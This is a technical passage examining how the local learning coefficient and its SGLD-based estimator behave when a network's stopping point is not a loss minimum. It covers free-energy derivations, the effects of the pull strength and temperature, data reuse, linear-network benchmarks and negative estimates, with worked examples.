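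The ceiling matters because a single negative eigenvalue can impose it. For x² + y² + t·z², the threshold is 3/2 when t is positive and 1 when t is zero or negative. With 100 million parameters, changing one small positive Hessian eigenvalue at a nondegenerate minimum to a negative one would cut the threshold from 50 million to 1. Numerical methods often cannot detect such a change.

### The free energy of a ball

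The learning coefficient is also the factor multiplying log n in the free energy. The free energy of a ball around w0 is finite whether or not w0 is a minimum, so one could try to read a coefficient from it. We replace L_n with L to keep sampling noise out of the calculation.

As n grows, the integral of exp(−n·L(w)) over the ball concentrates where L is smallest. If the gradient of L is nonzero throughout the ball, L is smallest on the boundary. This violates Lau and colleagues' assumption that an optimal parameter lies in the ball's interior.

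Suppose that L is exactly linear, with gradient g, on a ball of radius r. The lowest point is where the ball extends furthest in the direction −g, and its loss is r·|g| below L(w0). Now slice the ball at right angles to g. At a small height t above the lowest point, the slice is a ball of dimension d − 1 and radius about √(2rt), with a volume proportional to t^((d−1)/2). Adding up the slices to a height of ε/|g| gives a near-optimal volume proportional to ε^((d+1)/2). The free energy is therefore

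F = n·L(w0) − n·r·|g| + ((d + 1)/2)·log n + a bounded remainder

The exponent (d + 1)/2 is larger than d/2, the value for a regular model. The gradient direction contributes 1, and each of the other d − 1 directions contributes 1/2, as it would at the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. But here the contributions of 1/2 come from the curvature of the ball's surface, not the curvature of the loss, so a loss that depends linearly on one of its million parameters and not at all on the others still has an exponent of 500,000.5.

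On a cube the exponent changes again. If no component of g is zero, the lowest point is a corner, and the integral factorises into d one-dimensional integrals, each proportional to 1/n apart from its exponential factor, so the exponent of 1/n is d. If we rotate the cube until g is perpendicular to two of its faces, the loss is lowest at every point of one of them, and the exponent is 1.

Lin shows that this dependence on the region is a general feature of points on a boundary. At the origin, the function w1·w2² has threshold 2/3 on the triangle 0 ≤ w1 ≤ w2 ≤ 1 and 1/2 on its mirror image, 0 ≤ w2 ≤ w1 ≤ 1. He also proves that a boundary through a point can raise the threshold there but cannot lower it. The linear loss fits this result, since its threshold is 1 without a boundary and (d + 1)/2 or d with one, depending on the region's shape.

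Away from a minimum, the learning coefficient depends on the shape of the chosen region, so it does not describe the network. In the running example at (1, 0.5), the definition gives 3/2 for a disc of radius 0.1 and 2 for a square of side 0.2 with sides parallel to the axes. It would give 1 for a small region with one side along the appropriate level curve of L.

Another correction is larger than the log n term. Lau and colleagues motivate their estimator with an idealised version, which subtracts n·L_n(w*) from the free energy of the ball and divides by log n. For the disc at (1, 0.5) with n = 10,000, and again with L in place of L_n, this gives about −110. This value keeps falling as n grows because the disc contains points whose loss is about 0.10 lower than at its centre.

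The table below compares the running example with the bowl w1² + w2². The discs and squares are small, and the squares' sides are parallel to the axes.

| Point | Volume below threshold | Absolute difference | Free energy, disc | Free energy, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, minimum (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl, slope (0.5, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Running example, minimum (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
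| Running example, slope (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Running example, saddle (0, 0) | 0 | 1, with m = 2 | 3/2 | 2 |

All four methods agree at the minima and distinguish the two models there, but away from the minima they disagree and none of them distinguishes the models.

Enlarging the ball until it contains a minimum, and measuring the loss relative to that minimum, gives the coefficient of a nearby minimum, and someone has to decide how far away that minimum can be. For example, the stopping point (1.1, 1) is about 0.07 from the hyperbola, so a disc of radius 0.1 gives 1/2. For a classifier that separates its training data, the cross-entropy training loss may have no minimum at finite parameter values for a ball to contain.

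### Requirements for a replacement

A useful replacement should be sensitive to degeneracy, and equal loss is a poor guide to degeneracy away from a minimum. Suppose the bowl is the loss of a regression with two slopes whose true values are both 0. Moving from (0.5, 1) around a circle leaves the loss unchanged, although every point on the circle makes different predictions. In the running example, moving from (1, 0.5) along the hyperbola w1·w2 = 0.5 changes neither the loss nor the predictions, so only this second model has a redundant parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the same concern about any network that has not reached the optimal loss, since different functions can then have the same average loss.

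The replacement should also equal λ at true minima, so that Watanabe's results on free energy and prediction error still apply there. But SGD rarely lands exactly on a minimum, so this agreement is of little practical use if the value jumps immediately beside one, as it does with the absolute difference.

It should not depend on the region someone draws around w0, as the free energy on a slope does.

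Finally, like the LLC, it should stay the same under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates that preserve the loss.

These requirements conflict if the replacement uses only the values of L in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of w0. Wherever the gradient is nonzero, a local change of coordinates turns the loss into L(w0) + u, where u is one of the new coordinates. This applies to both the bowl at (0.5, 1) and the running example at (1, 0.5), so their losses become identical apart from the constant L(w0). Any number that doesn't depend on the coordinates or the constant must therefore be the same for both, however volume is defined, even though one model has two useful parameters and the other has one.

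A replacement therefore needs either more information than L provides near w0 or weaker requirements. One option is to use a different function that has a minimum at w0, such as a behavioural loss, which measures how far the outputs move from those of the network at w0. Another is to keep L but fix a distance or a loss scale, though the result then depends somewhat on the coordinates. The sampling estimator does this through a quadratic penalty on distance from w0, so it can return a finite number even when w0 is on a slope.

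Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied that estimator throughout training, while acknowledging that their checkpoints are typically not minima of the population loss. They suggest that the estimator may in effect measure the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the checkpoint, but they don't identify that function.

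## Replacing the population loss with the training loss

Nobody can evaluate the population loss L of a network trained on real data, so LLC estimates rely on the training loss L_n. The standard estimator samples parameters near the stopping point w0, averages their training loss, and subtracts the training loss at w0:

λ̂(w0) = nβ·(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w0))

Lau and colleagues define this estimator only for a local minimum of L, although the same code runs at any w0.

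### From the free energy to an average loss

To compute the idealised estimator, we subtract n·L_n(w*) from the free energy of a small ball around a local minimum w* of L, then divide by log n. The free energy is the logarithm of an integral over the whole ball, which is very hard to compute in high dimensions. Averages over sampled parameters are much easier to compute.

Watanabe found a way to replace the integral with a single average. Multiply the loss by an inverse temperature β and write

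F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ·L_n(w))·φ(w) dw

F(0) is 0 because the prior φ integrates to 1, and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F is the average of n·L_n(w) over parameters drawn with density proportional to exp(−nβ·L_n(w))·φ(w), so the free energy is the integral of this average from β = 0 to β = 1. A larger β gives more weight to parameters with lower loss, so the average falls as β rises, and it equals the free energy at exactly one β between 0 and 1. Watanabe proves that for large n this β is close to 1/log n. The average at β = 1/log n is called the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

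The volume law explains the choice β = 1/log n. If m = 1, the volume of parameters whose excess loss is close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1), and each of these parameters gets weight exp(−nβt). The average excess loss is then λ/(nβ), so n·L_n(w) averages n·L_n(w*) + λ/β. This average matches the free energy, n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n, when 1/β = log n. Solving for λ gives the estimator. In the running example, the excess loss is u², with u = w1·w2 − 1. It averages 1/(2nβ) under a density proportional to exp(−nβ·u²), so the estimate is 1/2.

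If we could evaluate L, any large value of nβ would work. We need a small β because L_n has sampling noise. If the total excess loss over n samples is k, noise changes it by about √k. At β = 1, the typical k is about λ, so for small λ the noise is as large as the quantity we want. At β = 1/log n, the typical k is λ·log n, and the relative noise shrinks as 1/√(log n).

The estimate converges slowly. If some parameter reproduces the true distribution, then by Watanabe's theorem the estimate has a random error with standard deviation below √(λ/(2·log n)), plus smaller terms of order 1/log n. With λ = 1/2 and a million samples, the bound is about 0.13. The random term disappears for regular models and in the running example. When m exceeds 1, WBIC has a further error as an estimate of the free energy, because it lacks the (m − 1)·log log n term in the expansion given by Imai (2019) in *On the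 overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*.

In practice, researchers often choose a different β because the sampler behaves better, as Chen and Murfet explain. They justify this with Watanabe's theorem, which covers β = β0/log n for any positive constant β0. But at a single dataset size every β has this form, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular β is small enough.

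### The quadratic pull and the sampler

The derivation so far assumes that the sampler stays inside a ball. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a quadratic pull towards w0, and sample from the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w0|²)

The localization strength γ sets how far the sampler can wander. The pull also changes the estimate, as we can see at a minimum where the loss is quadratic. A direction with curvature h then contributes

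(1/2)·nβh/(nβh + γ)

This is close to 1/2 when h is much larger than γ/(nβ) and close to 0 when h is much smaller. In the running example at (1, 1), the curvature h across the hyperbola is 4. With n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 1,086. The estimate is 0.50 at γ = 1, 0.49 at γ = 100 and 0.15 at γ = 10,000.

A strong pull therefore hides real curvature, while a weak one may not keep the sampler local. At any fixed γ, the Gaussian factor is a prior that is positive everywhere. As n grows, the loss term outweighs it, so the density should eventually concentrate on the most degenerate of the lowest minima anywhere in parameter space. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy with the pull has some coefficient of log n, and that the local version of WBIC recovers it. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under certain conditions on γ, but they don't prove this or state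 the conditions.

To sample from the density, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at w0, each step draws a minibatch of m samples with average loss L_m and updates

w ← w − (ε/2)·(nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ·(w − w0)) + noise

The noise is Gaussian with variance ε in each coordinate. The program discards the early steps, known as burn-in, and averages the minibatch losses over the rest. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD.

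According to Lau and colleagues, the step size ε matters most for accuracy. The estimate is too low if ε is too small for the sampler to spread out in the available time, and too high if ε is so large that each step overshoots. At (1, 1) in the running example, with γ = 1 and exact gradients, the estimate is 0.505 at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 0.56 at ε = 10⁻⁴, and the sampler diverges above about 9·10⁻⁴. At (10, 0.1), which computes the same function, the sampler diverges above about 2·10⁻⁵. Furman and Lau deal with such rescalings by preconditioning, which gives different directions different step sizes.

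Minibatches also add noise. With ε = 10⁻⁵, batches of 500 raise the running example's estimate by about 2%, but batches of 10 more than double it, to about 1.1.

To detect a bad step size, Lau and colleagues borrow a test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects some proposed steps to correct numerical errors. They compute the probability that MALA would accept each step and recommend keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. They also recommend running SGLD until the loss stops rising, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate.

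Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA, using full gradients, on a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons each. The estimates agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. The network being tested generated the labels without noise, so every sample's gradient was zero at the minimum. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about minibatch noise when the data are noisy.

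No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly here. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing convergence results assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast whenever N exceeds 1. In the running example, the gradient grows as the cube of the weights, which is also too fast. Watanabe's theorem requires a bounded parameter space, so it doesn't cover the Gaussian pull.

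### The coefficient of a fixed training loss

The LLC of L depends on the model and the true distribution, but not on any dataset. The LLC estimate depends on the dataset, on β and γ, and on how the sampler runs. If the assumptions hold, the estimate approaches the LLC as n grows. One can also keep the n samples fixed, treat L_n as an ordinary function, and find the volume exponent at one of its own minima. This gives the coefficient of L_n, which can be very different from the LLC of L.

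Suppose a network with d parameters fits N numerical targets exactly at w0. Let r_i(w) be the error on target i, so that the squared training loss is the average of r_i². The Jacobian is the N × d matrix of the errors' derivatives with respect to the parameters. If its rank at w0 is N, which requires d ≥ N, the implicit function theorem lets us use r_1, …, r_N as N of the d local coordinates. The loss is then (r_1² + … + r_N²)/N and doesn't depend on the other d − N coordinates. The region with loss below ε is a ball of radius √(Nε) in the first N coordinates, so its volume is proportional to ε^(N/2). The learning coefficient is therefore N/2, with multiplicity 1.

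Large networks with smooth activations usually have this geometry. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that if the network is wide enough, its zero-loss parameters typically form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of data points. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), covers networks with b outputs, where each data point removes b dimensions. Both results hold generically, meaning they may require an arbitrarily small change to the data.

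For example, take a network with a million weights that exactly fits 10,000 images, each with ten target outputs. There are 100,000 targets, so the coefficient of L_n is 50,000 wherever the Jacobian has full rank. It would also be 50,000 if the targets were random. At such points the coefficient of L_n depends only on the number of training targets, not on how complex the learned function is.

The rank condition is essential. If we train the two-weight network from the running example on three noise-free samples, all three errors are multiples of w1·w2 − 1. The Jacobian then has rank 1, and the coefficient is 1/2 instead of 3/2.

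The choice of β partly determines whether the estimate is closer to the LLC of L or to the coefficient of L_n. At a zero-loss point with a full-rank Jacobian, L_n has exactly N directions with positive curvature. By the quadratic formula above, each contributes almost 1/2 once β is large enough, so raising β on a fixed dataset moves the estimate towards N/2. At a smaller β, directions with curvature far below γ/(nβ) contribute almost nothing.

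Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a continuous-time version of SGLD without the pull, on a fixed dataset and at very large β. Here β multiplies the whole loss, as nβ does in the estimator. The process starts at a parameter with zero training loss and stays closer to the set of such parameters as β grows. Larsson divides this set into strata, each containing the points with a given coefficient and multiplicity, and derives a candidate for the limiting motion. In this candidate, the process moves continuously within a stratum and drifts towards strata with smaller coefficients, and the drift grows without bound as it approaches them.

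We can apply Larsson's two-dimensional example to the loss w1²·w2⁴, whose coefficient is 1/2 on the line w1 = 0 and 1/4 on the line w2 = 0. A process that starts on the first line drifts to the crossing, moves onto the second line and never returns. The product of β and the loss averages 1/2 while the process is on the first line and 1/4 while it is on the second. So at very large β the estimator's formula gives the coefficient of L_n for whichever stratum the sampler is on. If nothing holds the sampler near w0, that stratum may not contain w0.

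Larsson does not prove that the process converges to this limit, and the argument requires an analytic loss and noise of equal strength in all directions, which SGLD adds but ordinary SGD does not. If the zero-loss set is a smooth surface with a full-rank Jacobian, all its points belong to one stratum, so the coefficient cannot make the process more likely to be near one point than another. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) analyses this smooth case, and Larsson credits it with a proof that SGD drifts towards flatter parts of the surface. Larsson leaves open how these fixed-sample results relate to Watanabe's theory of L at large n.

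The loss in the estimator can also differ from the one minimised in training. Lau and colleagues trained some image classifiers with an added weight penalty but left the penalty out when sampling. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows a fixed loss that differs from the training loss, but treats the result as a true coefficient only near a local minimum of that fixed loss.

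### Using the same data twice

Watanabe's theorem uses the difference between the average loss and L_n(w*), where w* minimises L and does not depend on the training data. In practice, researchers replace w* with a trained parameter ŵ, which SGD found by reducing the loss on that data. L_n(ŵ) is usually below L_n(w*), so for the same sampled parameters this substitution raises the estimate by nβ·(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ)).

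In a regular model this increase is harmless. If the model can reproduce the true distribution, n·(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ)) averages about d/2, so at β = 1/log n the estimate rises by d/(2·log n). This cancels the error in the estimate at w*, which is too low by the same amount. The same happens in the running example, whose true coefficient is 0.5. The table gives its average estimate over many datasets of 10,000 samples, assuming perfect sampling and a weak pull.

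| Point | Data in the estimator | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), a minimum of L | any sample | 0.45 |
| minimum of L_n | the training sample | 0.50 |
| minimum of L_n | a fresh sample | 0.39 |

In singular models the errors may not cancel. Watanabe notes that n·(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ)) stays bounded as n grows but is much larger than d/2, because a singular model has more ways to fit the noise. He therefore considers it inappropriate to replace w* with the fitted parameter.

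The effect can be large for networks that memorise their data. Suppose a network fits 10,000 noisy targets exactly, with a noise variance of 1 and half the squared error as the loss. Its training loss is 0, while a parameter that computes the true function has a training loss of about 0.5. At β = 1/log n, this difference alone adds about 543 to the estimate for any fixed set of sampled parameters.

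Using fresh data for both terms of the estimator removes this effect, because SGD did not fit the fresh sample's noise. But ŵ is generally not a minimum of L, nor of the loss on the fresh sample. If nearby parameters have a lower loss on the fresh data, the estimate falls, which is why the average in the table is 0.39. In the running example this error shrinks as 1/log n. For a network that has memorised noisy labels, the error could be large and the estimate could be negative. The choice of data should matter less for a language model trained on each text only once.

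Watanabe also gives an estimator that needs no reference point. It subtracts the average total loss at inverse temperature β2 from the average at β1, then divides by 1/β1 − 1/β2. L_n(w*) cancels in the subtraction, and under the same assumptions the ratio converges to λ. In the running example it gives 1/2 for every row of the table, but it requires sampling at two temperatures.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, use the estimator (WBIC − n·T_n)/log n, where T_n is the training loss of the Bayesian prediction. This prediction averages the probabilities given by all parameters, weighted by the posterior, so the estimator doesn't need a single trained parameter as its reference point. The difference between n·T_n and n·L_n(w*) stays bounded as n grows, so it tends to zero when divided by log n. Takio and Suzuki prove that the estimator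 converges to the true coefficient.

They tested the estimator on a normal distribution, a mixture of Poisson distributions with a true coefficient of 0.75, and a mixture of four Gaussians with a true coefficient of 1.25. They report lower bias and variance than earlier estimators by Watanabe and Imai, which had large errors on small samples. These models are small enough that one can sample the whole posterior. That is much harder for a large network, and it would give a global coefficient instead of the coefficient at the stopping point.

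### The test on deep linear networks

The main evidence that the SGLD estimator works in large models comes from deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi derived exact global coefficients in 2024. The running example is the smallest such network with more than one layer, and Aoyagi's formula gives it a coefficient of 1/2.

Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes:

| Parameters (approx.) | Hidden layers | Layer widths | Samples | SGLD steps | Networks |
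|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

They drew the weights of each true network from a normal distribution and reduced the rank of about half the matrices at random. They used the network's own outputs, without added noise, as labels. They set γ = 1, used batches of 500, and discarded the first 90% of SGLD steps. Some runs failed because the sampler diverged.

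The first set of estimates used the true weights, which are an exact minimum of L. The second used weights that SGD found after 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. Both sets followed the theoretical values closely across all six sizes. This is strong evidence that SGLD can detect degeneracy in very large models, since a regular model with 100 million parameters would have a coefficient of 50 million.

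However, Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, while SGLD explores the neighbourhood of one minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the theoretical value is therefore only a lower bound on the correct answer at the tested point. Their newer benchmark computes the exact LLC at each point. It includes minima with the smallest possible coefficient in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and arbitrary minima in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

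Plain SGLD was accurate at the arbitrary minima but consistently underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, many runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each coordinate, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, though it tended to overestimate at the arbitrary minima. It also ranked networks more reliably, which matters more than the absolute value in many applications.

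The original experiment's agreement with theory only weakly supports the conjecture that the quadratic pull preserves the coefficient. In the largest networks, SGLD took 50,000 steps with ε = 2·10⁻⁸, so its noise could move a weight along a flat direction by only about 0.03. The pull at γ = 1 would allow a spread of about 1, so it had almost no effect, and the sampler stayed local because the run was short. What determines the region that such a sampler effectively explores is, according to Hitchcock and Hoogland, a central open problem.

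The test is also easier because the labels have no noise. With far more samples than input dimensions, L_n and L are both zero exactly when the network computes the true linear map. Near such a point, each is at most a constant multiple of the other, so they have the same learning coefficient. Minimising L_n also minimises L, so reusing the training data can do no harm. Lau and colleagues report that they saw no adverse effect from using the data twice, but this test was very unlikely to reveal one.

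Minibatch noise normally keeps SGD away from a minimum, but without label noise it disappears as the network approaches one. In the noise-free running example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces a small distance from the hyperbola by about 4% per step, or by a factor of about 10¹⁸ in a thousand steps. Deep networks converge more slowly, but Lau and colleagues trained theirs for 50,000 steps and describe the endpoints as minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested only exact minima in their linear networks. These benchmarks therefore show good agreement at or very near a minimum, but provide little evidence about an early checkpoint or a language model whose loss is still falling.

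## What the estimator computes when the gradient is not zero

The SGLD estimator returns nβ times the gap between the average loss of the sampled parameters and the loss at the stopping point w0. At a minimum of the training loss, this gap cannot be negative because no nearby parameter has a lower loss. At most stopping points, the loss still decreases in some directions, so the gap depends on how far the loss can fall as well as on its shape around w0.

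### The excess-loss identity

Let w* be a nearby minimum of the training loss. For any set of sampled parameters,

λ̂(w0) = nβ·(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)) − nβ·(L_n(w0) − L_n(w*))

The first term is the estimate that the same samples would give if we measured their loss relative to the minimum. The second is nβ times the excess loss at w0. The identity is exact for any sampler because it only adds and subtracts L_n(w*).

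Suppose the excess loss is 0.01. With a million samples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400, so the excess lowers the estimate by about 724. Hoogland and colleagues instead set nβ to m/log m, where m is the SGLD batch size. For m = 100, nβ is 21.7, and the same excess loss lowers the estimate by only 0.2.

Any error in the reference loss has the same effect. Lau and colleagues compute the reference on the whole dataset, which removes its minibatch noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland compute it on the first minibatch, so their estimates include that batch's noise multiplied by nβ.

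Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured how much the choice of reference loss affects the estimate. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ran five SGLD chains from each checkpoint with nβ = 10,000. The table gives the average estimates for three reference losses, using the same samples within each row.

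| Epoch | Training loss | Loss at the checkpoint | Lowest loss on the sampling path | Lowest loss sampled at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

The standard estimator uses the loss at the checkpoint as its reference. After one epoch, the sampled parameters had an average loss of about 0.48, below the checkpoint's 0.79, which makes the estimate very negative. Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate rises while the other two fall, so even the direction of change depends on the reference.

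Neither alternative is a safe replacement. A short path through a space of many dimensions may never reach the bottom of the basin, and the lowest of many noisy loss values tends to be too low. On the one-parameter loss u², whose coefficient is 1/2, Cai obtained 0.53 with the known minimum as the reference and 11.0 with the lowest noisy value on the path. The third reference adds all the progress that training has yet to make, so it mostly tracks the loss curve.

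### The estimate on a quadratic loss

The identity doesn't give the first term, which depends on where the sampler goes. We can calculate the whole estimate if the loss is quadratic near w0. Write s for nβ, and x for the displacement w − w0, measured along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Let g_i be the gradient and h_i the eigenvalue in direction i. Then

L_n(w0 + x) = L_n(w0) + Σ (g_i·x_i + ½·h_i·x_i²)

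With the quadratic pull of strength γ, the sampler's target density splits into one factor for each direction:

exp(−s·g_i·x_i − ½·(s·h_i + γ)·x_i²)

If s·h_i + γ is positive, this is a Gaussian with mean −s·g_i/(s·h_i + γ) and variance 1/(s·h_i + γ). The gradient shifts the sampler downhill, and the curvature and the pull limit both the shift and the spread. The average of x_i² is the squared mean plus the variance. Putting these averages into the loss and multiplying by s gives

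λ̂ = Σ ½·s·h_i/(s·h_i + γ) − Σ s²·g_i²·(½·s·h_i + γ)/(s·h_i + γ)²

Cai derives an equivalent formula, written in terms of the width of the pull, 1/√γ.

The first sum is the curvature contribution already derived for a minimum, added up over all directions. The second sum is never negative, so on a quadratic loss a gradient can only lower the estimate.

If all the eigenvalues are positive and the pull is very weak, the formula becomes

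λ̂ ≈ d/2 − s·Σ g_i²/(2h_i)

Here g_i²/(2h_i) is how far the loss falls between w0 and the minimum along direction i, so the second term is s times the excess loss, as in the identity. In a direction with zero curvature and a nonzero slope, the loss has no minimum, and the formula subtracts s²·g_i²/γ, which grows without limit as γ approaches zero. In a real network, higher-order terms eventually stop the loss from falling.

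When γ is much larger than every s·|h_i|, the result is

λ̂ ≈ (s/γ)·(½·tr H − s·|g|²)

where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues and |g| is the length of the gradient. The trace is an ordinary measure of sharpness and changes when we rescale the weights, so under a strong pull the estimate loses the coordinate independence of the LLC.

### The running example

For L = (w1·w2 − 1)² at (1, 0.5), the gradient is (−0.5, −1) and the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 0.5 and 2. With s = 21.7 and γ = 100, similar to settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for a language model, the two values of s·h_i + γ are 110.9 and 143.4. The curvature sum is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, and the gradient sum is 1.01 + 2.79 = 3.80, so the estimate is about −3.6. Numerical integration with the full quartic loss instead of its quadratic approximation gives −3.2.

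At (1, 0.99), the gradient's length is only about 0.028. The curvature sum is 0.233, the gradient sum is 0.002, and the estimate is 0.23. This is less than half of the true coefficient at the nearby minima because a pull of 100 removes more than half of the contribution of a direction with curvature 4. The gradient does not cause the low estimate, since the same settings also give 0.23 at the exact minimum (1, 1).

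The next table uses the full loss, with L in place of L_n and perfect sampling.

| Point | Excess loss | s = 21.7, γ = 1 | s = 21.7, γ = 100 | s = 72,400, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.23 | −6.7 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | −4.9 | −3.2 | −18,000 |

The last column uses the default β for a million samples. Its estimate is accurate at the minimum but badly wrong at (1, 0.99), where the network's slope is within 1% of the true value. The estimate with the smaller s is still reasonably accurate there. At (1, 0.5), where the loss is still 0.25 above its minimum, no column is close to 1/2, and strengthening the pull further only moves the estimate towards 0.

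The quadratic formula holds only if s·h_i + γ is positive in every direction. In a direction of negative curvature, γ must exceed s·|h_i|, or the quadratic approximation has no normalisable density. The saddle at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so at s = 21.7 the threshold is γ = 43.4. At γ = 100 the estimate there is about −0.2, although the gradient is zero. At γ = 10 the sampler eventually leaves the saddle for the region near the hyperbola of minima, and the estimate drops to about −20.

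### Short chains

These values describe a chain that has run long enough to settle into its target density. A chain starts at w0, where the pull is zero, so only the gradient and the injected noise affect the first step. With step size ε, the downhill movement changes the expected loss by −(ε/2)·s·|g|² and the noise changes it by (ε/2)·tr H, ignoring smaller terms. The loss therefore rises at first only if

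tr H > s·|g|²

At (1, 0.5) with s = 21.7, the right-hand side is 27 and exceeds the trace of 2.5, so the loss falls from the first step. At (1, 0.99) with the same s, the right-hand side is only 0.02 and the trace is 3.96, so the loss rises. With the default s for a million samples, the right-hand side at (1, 0.99) becomes 57 and the loss falls.

Under a strong pull, the settled estimate is positive only if tr H exceeds 2s·|g|². This condition is stricter than the one for a short run because the sampler's spread settles in half the time its average position takes. If the trace lies between s·|g|² and 2s·|g|², the loss first rises and later falls below its starting value, so the estimate at the same checkpoint changes from positive to negative as the run gets longer.

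Each direction needs several times 2/(ε·(s·h_i + γ)) steps to settle. Flat directions take longest, because only the pull from γ brings the sampler back. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used chains of 4,000 steps with ε = 0.00005 and γ = 0.01, for which 2/(ε·γ) is 4 million steps.

In the transformer runs, as in the largest linear networks, chain length limited the sampler's spread more than the pull did. After T steps, noise spreads the sampler by about √(εT) in each flat direction, which is 0.45 for these runs. A pull of strength γ = 1/(εT) would allow the same spread, so these chains stayed about as local as if γ had been 5. Two studies with the same γ can therefore sample very different regions if their step sizes or chain lengths differ, and doubling the chain length changes what the estimator measures as well as its precision.

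When the network is at a minimum, stopping the sampler too early usually makes the estimate too low. On a steep slope, it makes the estimate too high because the loss has not finished falling. Neither early estimate is systematically closer to a learning coefficient.

### Negative estimates

A true LLC is always positive, so a negative estimate is clearly wrong. Unless minibatch noise is responsible, the chain spent much of its time at parameters with lower loss than w0. Lau and colleagues list two causes. The stopping point may not be near a local minimum of L, or it may be near one and the chain may move to a region with lower loss.

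The loss trace, a plot of the loss at each sampling step, often distinguishes a chain that starts on a slope from one that escapes from a minimum. On a slope, the loss starts to fall almost at once. When a chain escapes from a minimum, the loss usually first settles above its starting value and then drops.

How easily the sampler escapes the region around w0 depends on nβ. If a barrier of height b separates w0 from a better region, the target density at the top of the barrier is exp(−nβ·b) times the density at w0, ignoring the pull toward w0. For b = 0.1, this factor is about 0.1 at nβ = 21.7 and effectively zero at nβ = 72,400. A small nβ makes the estimate less sensitive to excess loss but makes escape easier.

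*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) sampled the whole posterior of a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. In this network's main solutions, the weight vectors form polygons. With 1,000 data points, every chain moved between several kinds of solution. With 4,000, most chains started near a variant of the pentagon and rarely left, and only one of them found the hexagon, which has lower loss. If some chains happen to leave a region while others stay, their average describes neither the region they left nor the one they reached.

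A positive estimate does not show that w0 is a minimum. Take a bowl with 1,000 parameters and curvature 1 in every direction, at a point where the gradient has length 1. With s = 21.7 and γ = 100, the curvature sum is 89.2 and the gradient sum is 3.5. The resulting estimate of 85.7 looks unremarkable, even though the point is half a unit of loss above the minimum. In a large network, thousands of curved directions can also outweigh a substantial gradient. The sign change in Cai's standard estimates between epochs 8 and 9 shows only that the curvature term overtook the gradient term at those settings, not that training had reached a minimum.

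Discarding runs with negative estimates can also mislead. For their image classifiers, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once per set of experiments and removed negative and divergent runs by hand. They report that such runs were rare and did not change the curves. If negative runs are common, removing them raises the average and discards the best evidence that a checkpoint lies on a slope.

### Choosing the pull and the temperature

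Hoogland and colleagues recommend making the pull γ as weak as possible without letting chains escape to better optima, and making β as large as possible, up to 1/log n.

They say they chose a smaller β to reduce the computation that sampling needs. As n grows, the default nβ grows almost in proportion, and the step size has to shrink to keep the updates stable. The gradient term then overwhelms the injected noise, so the sampler needs larger batches to reduce gradient noise and longer chains to explore. By the excess-loss identity, each unit of excess loss also lowers the estimate by nβ. This is a second reason to use a smaller β, and it matters more at unfinished checkpoints.

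Lowering nβ at a fixed γ also makes the estimator miss more of the gently curved directions. Lowering γ to compensate lets the sampler travel further. At a true minimum, one can often find settings that avoid both problems, but on a slope there may be none, as the bottom row of the last table suggests.

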